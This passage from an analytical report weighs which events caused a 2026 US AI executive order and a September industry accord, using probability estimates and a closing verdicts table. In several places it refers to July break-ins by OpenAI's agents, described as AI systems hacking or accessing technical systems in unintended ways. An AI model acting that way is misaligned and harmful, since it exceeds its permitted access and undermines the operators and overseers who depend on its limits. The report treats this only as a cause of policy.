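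The break-ins by OpenAI's agents are the most likely reason for the wider scope. Under the accord, companies are to ensure that models "do not hack or access technical systems in unintended ways". This fits the July break-ins better than Mythos, where the main fear was what people might do with the model. Suppose such wording had a 70 per cent chance of appearing if the break-ins were necessary for the accord, and a 20 per cent chance if they weren't. That ratio of 3.5 would raise a 40 per cent starting probability that they were necessary to 70 per cent. Company employees and Amodei had also publicly called for ways to slow AI development, but the accord doesn't commit anyone to slowing it.

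*Trump's AI "constitution" crowns day of accelerating ambition* (Basu, 2026) reports that Sacks said companies were "accepting responsibility" thanks to Trump's leadership, while Amodei called the accord only "a start". Sacks had a reason to present the matter as settled and Amodei had a reason to present it as unfinished, so neither comment helps much to identify the cause. Drafts from before and after 21 July would be more useful for that.

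### Verdicts

| Part of the outcome | Verdict | What could change it |
|---|---|---|
| An order existed | The arrival of models like Mythos was probably necessary; officials and existing testing programmes shaped the response | A draft from before 7 April that already gave the government early access |
| Safety advocates influenced how officials read Mythos | Plausible but unsettled | Briefing papers from April 2026, or testimony from Bessent's staff about whom they consulted |
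| Trump signed in June | Mythos probably explains why it was that spring; Sacks's call probably explains much of the 12-day delay | Trump's call records for 20 and 21 May, or testimony from Wiles that he had already decided |
| The order was voluntary, with no licensing | The White House settled this before 21 May, in keeping with Trump's dislike of regulation; Sacks's earlier part is unknown | Drafts from early May showing when the ban on licensing appeared and who asked for it |
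| Early access fell from 90 days to 30 | Industry objections very probably mattered; Sacks's call has roughly an even chance of having been necessary | A marked-up draft from the weekend before the signing |
| Early access covered only cyber risk | Mythos's abilities are the most likely reason | A draft that included biological risk, with a record of who removed it |
| The September accord covered more risks | The July break-ins were probably necessary | A draft of the accord from before OpenAI disclosed them |
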